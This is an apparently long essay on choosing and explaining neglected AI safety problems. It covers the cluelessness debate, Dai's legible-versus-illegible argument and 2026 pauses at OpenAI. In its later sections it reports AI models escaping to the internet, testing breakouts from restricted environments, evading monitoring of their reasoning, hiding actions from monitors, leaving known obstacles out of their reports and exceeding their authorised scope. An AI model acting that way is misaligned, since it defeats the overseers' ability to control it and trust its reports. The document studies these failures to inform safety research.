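In 2025 he illustrated the third premise with AI control, which means finding ways to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted. He supposed that work on control lowers the chance of a permanent takeover by AI by 2 percentage points. It raises the chance of a future run by benevolent people by 1 point, of one run by malevolent people by 0.1, and of all other outcomes by 0.9. He then gave each future a value. With 0.7 for the AI's future, 2 for the benevolent one, −0.2 for the malevolent one and 0 for the rest, the effect of the work is

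(−0.02 × 0.7) + (0.01 × 2) + (0.001 × −0.2) + (0.009 × 0) = +0.0058

If the benevolent future is worth only 0.2, the total becomes −0.0122, and the work does harm. He considers both values reasonable and sees no principled way to choose between them.

Many readers will object to the 0.7, since it implies that a future run by AI systems that took over by force would be quite good. Replacing it with 0 makes the work's value positive for either value of the benevolent future. But he has other examples that don't depend on that number. In one, research on control makes companies complacent, which slightly raises the chance of a takeover.

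DiGiovanni's argument applies only to people who choose a problem because of its effect on the whole future, which is the reason many people in effective altruism give for working on AI. DiGiovanni accepts that people have other reasons to act, such as honesty and compassion, and that they can make sound judgements about local goals in familiar settings. For example, a company that wants its chatbot to stop reinforcing delusions doesn't need to know how this affects the next million years.

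### Do the unknown effects cancel out?

The most common reply is that unknown consequences are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out and people can act on the ones they know about. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing whether the good outweighs the bad is different from knowing that they are equal. Each newly discovered consequence should change what people expect of the undiscovered ones, and nobody knows by how much. One commenter countered that this was great news, because people who have information about the direction of their errors can correct for them and act. DiGiovanni replied that the information points in several directions and that the overall correction is unclear.

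That reply is consistent, but it makes the argument hard to test, because a defender can call any evidence a critic brings one more consideration of unclear weight.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objects that people can't precisely model the consequences of taking a job or starting a company either, yet they aren't clueless about those decisions. DiGiovanni says people become clueless when a comparison starts to depend on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. He thinks this is clearly true of comparisons about the impartial good, because people understand the mechanisms poorly and have a bad record of discovering considerations that reverse their plans. People may or may not be clueless about whether to work on an overlooked AI problem, depending on how far ahead the consequences matter.

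*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026) compares the worry to radical scepticism, the view that people can't know whether the outside world exists. Philosophers have never refuted the sceptic to the sceptic's satisfaction, and most people reasonably go on believing that tables exist. The comparison is weaker for the far future, because people constantly get feedback about tables but none about events a thousand years from now.

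### Coin flips and degrees of support

In August 2026 an online forum for effective altruists held a competition for critiques of the argument and received 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). The judges were DiGiovanni himself, his collaborator Jesse Clifton and the philosopher Andreas Mogensen. They gave the winner $2,500 but withheld a prize of up to $50,000 because none of the essays had significantly changed their minds. All three knew the subject well, but the panel was hardly neutral, since Mogensen had defended a related conclusion in *Maximal cluelessness* (2019).

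Much of the debate is about the maximality rule, which Mogensen's paper relied on. A person who can't settle on one probability for an event may have a set of probabilities that all seem reasonable. Under the rule, action A is better than action B only if A has the higher expected value on every probability in the set.

The winner, Thornley (2026), in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, accepts sets of probabilities and argues that people can still rule some actions out. Suppose nobody has any idea whether a claim X is true, so that any probability from under 1% to over 99% seems reasonable. There are three options:

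- save 100 lives if X is true
- save 100 lives if X is false
- save one life for certain

Neither bet beats the certain option on every probability. If X has a probability of 0.5%, for example, the first bet saves only half a life on average. But a person can also flip a fair coin to decide which bet to take. If *p* is the probability of X, the coin flip saves

0.5 × 100p + 0.5 × 100(1 − p) = 50

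lives on average, whatever *p* is. Fifty beats one on every probability, so even by the standard of the first premise, the coin flip is better than the certain option. Thornley concludes that people should avoid any action that isn't best on at least one reasonable probability, and may choose one that is. In practice they could make their best guess at the probabilities and do whatever it favours, which is nearly what they would have done before hearing the argument.

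The example works, but applying it to real choices is harder. Thornley claimed that giving exactly $5 to a certain charity could be ruled out, because no amount of reflection would show that $5.00 was better than both $4.99 and $5.01. A commenter pointed out that this doesn't show that $5.00 is worse than either. Thornley agreed that the test fails and replaced it with one that is harder to carry out. Clifton's more basic doubt was that an action can be best on one reasonable probability and terrible on another. For instance, staying at a fairly responsible AI company might look best on one view, while on another it is better to leave and campaign for a pause, so being best on a single view is a weak reason to choose a career.

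Magnus Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, which shared second place, attacks the maximality rule directly. If an action's expected value could be anywhere from −1 to 100, the rule treats it as no better than doing nothing, exactly as it would if the range ran from −100 to 1. Vinding proposes a degree of support instead. For a range that includes zero, one simple version is

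D = (lowest + highest) / (highest − lowest)

which gives 99/101, or 0.98, for the first range and −0.98 for the second. A value of 1 would mean that the action is better than doing nothing throughout the range. On this view people should bet on the best-supported strategies in proportion to their support. Vinding suggests research that improves such estimates, and building up money and skilled people for later use.

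DiGiovanni replied that the ends of the range are so vague that he can't tell whether the upside or the downside is larger. He also expects building up resources to have large side effects that nobody can foresee. Clifton noted that the version of the formula for comparing two actions has a technical fault, because adding the same background events to both can reverse their order. Vinding regards the formulas as simple examples, and the general point holds despite these objections. Treating −1 to 100 like −100 to 1 is a strange way to handle evidence, and the maximality rule needs a better defence than the faults of every alternative.

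The other essay in second place, *Bottom-up bracketing*, proposes asking how each affected person fares and setting aside the people for whom the answer is unclear. This approach would tend to favour work with near-term benefits. Even a judge who found it persuasive doubted that it would give much guidance, because almost any action is good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

These replies make it doubtful that every pair of actions is incomparable, though none of them shows that a particular project will improve the whole future. Someone proposing work on an overlooked problem can avoid much of the difficulty by saying whom the work should help and by when, since a claim about the next ten years is easier to correct than one about all of history.

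### Halting AI development

Wei Dai gave a different kind of answer in an online exchange with DiGiovanni. Dai partly agrees with the argument, though he says he is unsure. He thinks unawareness is less of a problem for halting AI development than for any other course, because a halt would change the present least and so be the easiest to predict and steer. After a halt, people could search patiently for crucial considerations until they seemed to have found the most important ones, and only then go ahead with AI.

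This is plausible for the next few decades. Without new AI systems, the world would stay closer to the recent past, which people know something about. This argument would not satisfy DiGiovanni, who has made a similar objection even to saving money for later. Any delay changes who holds power and which opportunities are missed, and those effects could last. A worldwide halt would also be unfamiliar, because governments would have to enforce it against companies and one another, perhaps for a long time. If, as Dai argues, people must solve every one of several separate problems, a halt that ended early would miss most of the benefit.

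DiGiovanni suggests a more modest project of testing forecasting methods on subjects where people have discovered crucial considerations at different rates. If a method kept working on the subjects with the most reversals, we would have some reason to trust it on AI.

### A staged procedure

A searcher can't settle these disputes before deciding what to do next week. It is more practical to spend a little, learn something, and decide again. The four stages below follow from the calculations and from the mistakes of 1976:

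1. **A short look, of about two days.** Apply the four checks. Search for earlier work under other names and in other fields, and ask two or three people who would know. Write down a rough probability that the problem is serious, so that it is possible to see later whether the evidence changed it.
2. **A written case, of about five pages.** Describe the mechanism, who would suffer and by when, and what the proposed work would achieve. Give a range for the size of the harm, and correct the estimate for its low reliability. Include the likeliest way the work could backfire, and name a result that would show the worry to be false.
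3. **An outside critique.** Pay at least two people to attack the case, one who knows the subject and one who tends to doubt such claims. Pay them the same whatever they conclude. Someone other than the author should judge whether the objections succeed.
4. **A stopping rule, agreed before the main work begins.** Set a budget, a date and a result that would end the project. If the project stops, publish the reasons, so that the next person to have the idea can check them.

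Stages 1 and 3 can also end the project. A sensible rule at each stage is to stop when the likely benefit of the next one doesn't justify the effort. Reflection needs a limit too, because there may always be one more consideration that reverses the conclusion. *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West, 2026) treats unawareness partly as a lack of time to work out what known facts imply. On that model, people can estimate their remaining unawareness and so know when they have deliberated enough. This seems reasonable for the implications of known facts, but it offers less protection against facts that nobody has discovered.

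At the doctor's surgery where an AI model sorts patients' messages, the worry was that some patients would stop mentioning embarrassing symptoms because a machine reads their messages first. A short search would turn up evidence against this. In 2014 Gale Lucas and colleagues had people talk about their health to an on-screen interviewer. Those who believed a computer was running it were less afraid to disclose things than those who believed a person was. The study makes the worry less likely than it first seemed but doesn't rule it out, because a nurse and a doctor at the surgery may read the message later.

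The written case would make a narrower claim, such as that surgeries get fewer messages about sexual health, incontinence and drinking within a year of adopting the system. A critic might say that patients could be phoning instead, so the researchers would have to count calls as well. They could then compare 20 surgeries that use the system with 20 that don't, and agree beforehand to drop the idea if the groups differed by less than 10% after a year.

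## Making an obscure problem clear to those who decide

A problem that withstands outside critique must still be made clear to people who can act on it. Wei Dai argued in November 2025 that doing this may be worth almost as much as solving the problem. If he is right, many AI safety researchers are working on the wrong things.

### Dai's argument

In Dai's terms, company leaders and policymakers can see a legible problem and can't see an illegible one. The case he makes in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* relies on four premises:

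1. Leaders are unlikely to release a powerful AI system, or let others release one, while a safety problem they can see looks unsolved.
2. They may well release it while a problem they can't see is unsolved.
3. After the release, it may be too late to solve the problems that remain.
4. Leaders are unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem they can't see.

Dai concludes that solving a legible problem removes a reason to delay release, so researchers have less time for the illegible problems. He compares this to making AI systems more capable, and thinks it may do more harm than good. Explaining an illegible problem, he argues, gives researchers more time, because leaders who understand it will delay release until somebody solves it. He also thinks explaining the problem is more likely to help than working on a solution without explaining it, since leaders may ignore the solution as long as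 they see no need for it.

The argument is about catastrophes that could end civilisation or permanently cripple it. Someone who cares mainly about the people using chatbots today could accept the whole argument without changing what they do.

Dai's argument leads to odd advice. If a researcher explains an illegible problem so well that leaders see it, she should then move to one they still can't see, because solving the first would now hasten the release of AI systems. One reader objected that this treats problems as either legible or illegible. People often come to understand a problem gradually, and watching somebody try to solve it can help them.

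### A small model of the argument

Suppose a company will have a powerful system ready in year 4. Researchers will solve the legible problems in year 6, and they need until year 10 to solve an illegible one. Let *q* be the chance that leaders wait for every problem they can see. If they don't wait, they release the system in year 4. The average release date is then

4(1 − q) + 6q = 4 + 2q

Even if leaders are certain to wait, they release the system in year 6, four years too early for the illegible problem.

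Suppose extra funding lets researchers finish the legible problems in year 5 instead. The average release date becomes 4 + *q*, which is *q* years earlier. The lost time matters only if somebody might have used it to solve the illegible problem, so suppose there was a 10% chance of a lucky breakthrough between years 5 and 6.

Alternatively, somebody could explain the illegible problem to leaders before year 4. With probability *q*, the leaders would then delay release until that problem is solved too, or until year 10 at the latest. The table shows the chance that researchers solve the illegible problem before release.

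| Chance that leaders wait (*q*) | Nobody intervenes | Legible problems solved a year early | Illegible problem explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 5% | 0% | 50% |
| 20% | 2% | 0% | 20% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The harm from the extra funding is the drop from the second column to the third, and the benefit of explaining the problem is the rise from the second column to the fourth. Both are proportional to *q*, so both halves of Dai's argument weaken as leaders become less likely to wait. Explaining the problem is as good as solving it if leaders are certain to wait, but only about a fifth as good if there is a 20% chance that they will.

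One benefit of working on legible problems grows as *q* falls. Leaders who don't wait will release the system in year 4 even if those problems are unsolved, so solving one by then prevents the harm it would have done. People who think leaders rarely wait therefore have good reason to do the work that Dai discourages.

### Whether leaders waited in 2026

Dai's readers doubted Premise 1 most. Many pointed to competition, and one said that since applications moved from CDs to servers, software developers have made a habit of releasing them early, letting users find the faults and repairing them later.

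OpenAI paused the use or training of its models several times in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that in July the company paused access to a model built for long tasks after limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that its tests had missed. The attack on Hugging Face led to longer interruptions, including a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, on OpenAI's latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives another reason for slowing down: early evidence that the coming Astra model might be capable of extremely dangerous cyberattacks.

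In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026) reports that the company also cancelled that model's October release after it failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty.

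These decisions take money, time or computing power. OpenAI said that its new security standards had been very expensive and had delayed its research. It estimated that monitoring its models took about 20% as much computing power as running them. So there is some chance that leaders will put off such decisions, at least at OpenAI.

The September pause also ended much as Dai would predict, once the problem looked solved to OpenAI. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found before resuming training. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, the two outside groups that had examined the Hugging Face attack, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI told them it had since repaired all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

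But none of these waits lasted long. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, at most seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have come out. In the model, leaders who wait do so for years. If they always waited, but for no more than three months, they would release the system early in the model's fifth year, with every problem still unsolved. Explaining the illegible problem would then delay the release by at most three months.

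Leaders can also release a restricted version of a system instead of waiting. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) notes that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, met the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks, its highest level of danger. Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* quotes Altman as saying that meeting safety standards had taken "some extra time". The released version refuses advanced hacking tasks. That may be a reasonable compromise, but it means leaders who see a danger are less likely to hold back than premise 1 suggests.

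GPT-6.2 raises a further doubt, because OpenAI released it after measuring faults in its behaviour. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 because the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. The comparison is with GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 may still be an improvement on the withheld model.

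A problem that researchers have largely solved can also come back. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* claims that Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than its predecessor. Within weeks, OpenAI was withholding the next version, partly because it did not stay within its scope well enough.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under its new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A company with such a policy might see a danger clearly and still go ahead because a rival is close behind.

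All the pauses described here were at one company, and much of the evidence is the company's own statements. The longer pauses followed security failures or failed tests, so they are weak evidence of whether leaders would wait for a slow or philosophical problem. On this evidence, premise 1 is true only in a weak form. Leaders will sometimes wait a few weeks for a problem that has just caused serious trouble, and explaining a problem is probably worth much less than solving it.

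Explaining a problem can also help by attracting people and money. If that let researchers solve the illegible problem by year 4 instead of year 10, they would finish before release. This is a better reason for explaining problems than the one Dai emphasises, because it holds even if leaders never wait.

### Objections to working on illegible problems

Researchers may have to solve an easier problem before they can solve a harder one. Dai attributes this view, in his own words, to Paul Christiano, who might put it differently. The example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. RLHF helps with the legible problem of making today's models behave. It might also teach researchers what they need to know to align far more capable systems, a less legible problem.

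Dai replies that he would question the details of this dependency and ask Christiano whether some still less legible problem would be safer and more valuable to work on. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because the less legible problem may have prerequisites too. But people who raise the objection should be able to name the harder problem and say what the easier work will teach them about it, since otherwise almost any research could count as a first step.

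Other critics expect many obscure problems to become clear without much help. As AI systems improve, more of their faults show up in ordinary use. One reader gave ChatGPT's release and the reports of delusions as examples. If so, researchers should spend less time persuading people and more time preparing solutions for when leaders want them.

This makes sense for problems that show up early and do limited damage. But the delusions are a poor argument for waiting, because they became widely known only after users were harmed. If a problem first appeared in a system capable of taking control, there might be no time to use an untested solution. Dai also doubts that leaders will recognize certain philosophical problems on their own.

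Legible problems are often more tractable as well. One critic pointed this out in reply to Dai, whose comparison assumes that the problems are equally tractable. Once researchers can reproduce a fault in a model built to show it, they can try remedies and measure the results. The critic thinks safety work is most valuable just before AI becomes dangerously capable, when problems will be easiest to demonstrate. Dai's advice could lead researchers to abandon a problem just as they become able to solve it. The critic conceded that the problem would also be less neglected by then, so one more researcher might add less.

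The same critic argued that much work on legible problems doesn't hasten release. The critic's example was Anthropic's model spec, a document that sets out how the company's AI should behave. The critic thought Anthropic was extremely unlikely to delay a model because its spec was poor. Without Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher whose move to Anthropic had prompted Dai's post, the critic expected that the spec would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon.

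Dai has suggested restricting the argument to problems that actually delay releases. When asked for examples, he suggested that the most effective at delaying them was probably "wokeness" at xAI, and something like a model that openly wished for human extinction at most other companies. Much safety research deals with neither problem, so the restriction makes the argument's conclusion much narrower.

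Some work on legible problems may even encourage delay. Another reader mentioned research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. If attackers keep defeating every new defence, the published results give policymakers a reason to be cautious.

### When a fix makes another problem worse

John Wentworth, who thinks most alignment researchers choose problems that are too easy, agreed with much of Dai's post. But he was less worried that progress on legible problems would give people false confidence than that researchers' methods would make the illegible problems worse, which he thought they often do. His main example was RLHF.

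He didn't explain how in that comment, but the sycophantic update to ChatGPT suggests one possibility. Training on people's ratings can make a model obviously more pleasant to use while also making it better at telling people what they want to hear, which is easy to miss.

Dai asked why Wentworth didn't worry about both dangers. Wentworth replied that he was suspicious of any argument that people should avoid making a clear improvement because others will respond badly to it. Dai pointed out that the usual case against making AI more capable has the same form, since a capable system does harm only if someone deploys it too early or fails to secure it. Wentworth had already said that the two cases differ in degree, because capabilities research directly builds the dangerous thing. The difference is real but too small to show that Dai's argument is wrong.

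Wentworth's worry applies whether or not leaders delay a release, because a method can make a hidden fault worse without changing the release date. The remedy is also different, since researchers can keep working on legible problems if they check what else their methods do to the model.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it was training its models more thoroughly against unsafe behaviour, and in November it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitoring in some tests. That sequence doesn't show that the training caused the evasion. A useful check would be to train two copies of a model, one with the extra safety training and one without, and compare how often each evades the monitor.

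### How to explain a problem

In the doctor's surgery where an AI model sorts patients' messages, for example, the manager judges the model by how often a nurse corrects it, but the nurse gradually stops reading the messages it marks as routine. Someone who has noticed this could take five steps to make the problem clear to those who decide.

1. **Choose the audience.** The manager is a better choice than the nurse, because she decides how to measure the model. One of Dai's readers advised talking to the people concerned first and then explaining the consequences in terms of their own incentives. The manager may care most about complaints, while the company that sells the model may care more about being sued.
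2. **Name the problem.** Readers of Dai's post spent some time trying to improve its title. One argued that people tend to remember the point that a title makes, and suggested "Legible AI problems are not the bottleneck". Dai kept his own title, but admitted that he sometimes avoids putting the conclusion in a title because people might then not read the post. For the manager, "fewer corrections can mean more missed patients" would be clearer than "oversight decay".
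3. **Show the mechanism.** The manager needs to see how the model's score can improve while patients become less safe. Suppose the model marks 1,000 messages a week as routine, of which 10 are really urgent, and the nurse spots every mistake in the messages she reads:

| Share of routine messages she reads | Corrections per week | Error rate the manager sees | Urgent messages missed |
|---|---|---|---|
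| 100% | 10 | 1.0% | 0 |
| 50% | 5 | 0.5% | 5 |
| 20% | 2 | 0.2% | 8 |

4. **Build a demonstration.** A second nurse could read every message that the model marked as routine in a recent week. If she found eight urgent ones that nobody had noticed, the manager would have eight actual patients to think about.
5. **Find an advocate inside.** A doctor responsible for patient safety could raise the problem when the surgery next reviews the model. An outsider might not know when the review was or who would be there.

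A good demonstration is easy to run and repeat. One of Dai's readers, who works with students considering media careers, tests AI image tools by asking for cigarette advertisements aimed at children. The reader reported that Microsoft's tool had produced them for years and had only recently begun to refuse. Anyone can see what is wrong with such a picture, and checking whether another tool does the same takes seconds.

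Another reader compared the task to research on ageing. The reader suggested that someone working on ageing full time should first work out which theory of its root cause is correct, then look for the easiest experiment that would convince other biologists, rather than start by developing a drug. If the experiment worked, many more people would be looking for the drug.

A demonstration will be most persuasive to AI companies if it concerns something they already plan to do. One independent researcher described working out how companies will most likely try to align their systems and how that attempt will most likely fail, then explaining the failure clearly enough for them to avoid it. When METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI, the weaknesses they found included one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. This gave OpenAI's engineers a specific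 flaw to fix, which a general warning about weak monitoring would not have done.

Leaders may fix only what the demonstration showed them. Microsoft could block the words "cigarette" and "toddler", for example, and its tool would still produce alcohol ads aimed at ten-year-olds. Whoever builds a demonstration should therefore keep a few variations private and try them after the company announces a fix.

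One commenter pointed out that a person can think about illegible problems and then join Anthropic to explain them to its employees, and Dai hoped that Carlsmith would do more of this. But the OpenAI staff who disliked the sycophantic version of ChatGPT couldn't stop its release. An advocate inside a company needs some influence over the decision, or access to someone who has it. Advocates may also come to see things the company's way, or the company may treat having hired them as proof that it is dealing with the problem.

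Persuading people of only one danger is also risky. Dai thinks the Machine Intelligence Research Institute focuses too heavily on the possibility of takeover by a misaligned AI. If somebody announced a breakthrough in alignment, policymakers who had heard no other argument for caution would see no reason to keep waiting, even though other serious problems would remain. Anyone explaining one problem to policymakers should probably mention a few others, even if there isn't time to explain them properly.

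Publicizing a problem can also do harm. It is hard to see how the surgery's findings would speed up AI development, so one reader greatly overstated the risk in claiming that any alignment problem that becomes widely understood will end up helping people build more capable AI, and that science offers no exceptions. But an account of how agents avoid monitoring could help someone build agents that do so. In such cases it is safer to tell the company first and publish the details after it has fixed the fault.

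### Persuading leaders that they are missing something

*Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* describes an alternative to explaining safety problems one by one, which came out of Dai's discussion with a commenter, Will Petillo. Leaders could learn that there are probably important safety problems that neither they nor their advisers can see. They would then understand that it is very risky to release a powerful system just because every problem they know about looks solved. Dai thinks this approach might achieve more.

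A company's own history is probably the best evidence to show its leaders. In July 2026, OpenAI found failures in a model only by using it, because its tests had missed them. Someone could list every serious kind of failure that a company discovered over the past three years and mark the ones it found only after its tests were complete. If many were marked, the company's leaders would have good reason to expect its tests to miss more.

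It is hard to know what leaders should do about a warning of unknown problems. Nobody can show that an unknown problem is solved, so leaders who took the warning literally might never release anything. They need a rule for when to stop waiting. For example, a company could agree to release a system widely only after going three months without finding a new kind of serious failure.

That rule sounds strict but proves very little. If new kinds of failure turn up at random, at an average rate of *r* per month, the chance of finding none in *T* months is

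e^(−rT)

If new kinds of failure turn up independently at an average rate r, the chance of finding none in time T falls to 5% when rT is about 3. Three months without a new kind of failure therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only a rate above about one per month. To rule out more than one a year, the company would have to go three years without finding any. It would also have to keep looking just as hard, because a company that stopped looking would find none even if they existed. Outsiders should probably do at least some of the searching.

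OpenAI did something similar in August 2026. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it checked its safeguards and gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended. So leaders can wait for general reassurance, not only for the repair of a particular fault. But this wait was short too, and the company's later post *Path to Astra* says the run restarted on 28 August.

Dai also hopes that future AI advisers will understand problems that human leaders can't. An adviser could explain a difficult argument as many times as necessary, at whatever level the leader needed. But many of Dai's problems are philosophical, so the adviser would have to be good at philosophy, and he thinks few people see the need to work on that. One commenter wondered whether developers could improve an AI's philosophical ability faster than its other abilities. Good philosophers reason precisely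 and notice when they are confused, and these skills would make an AI more capable at almost everything else. Building a wiser adviser could therefore speed up the development of the AI systems that leaders need advice about.
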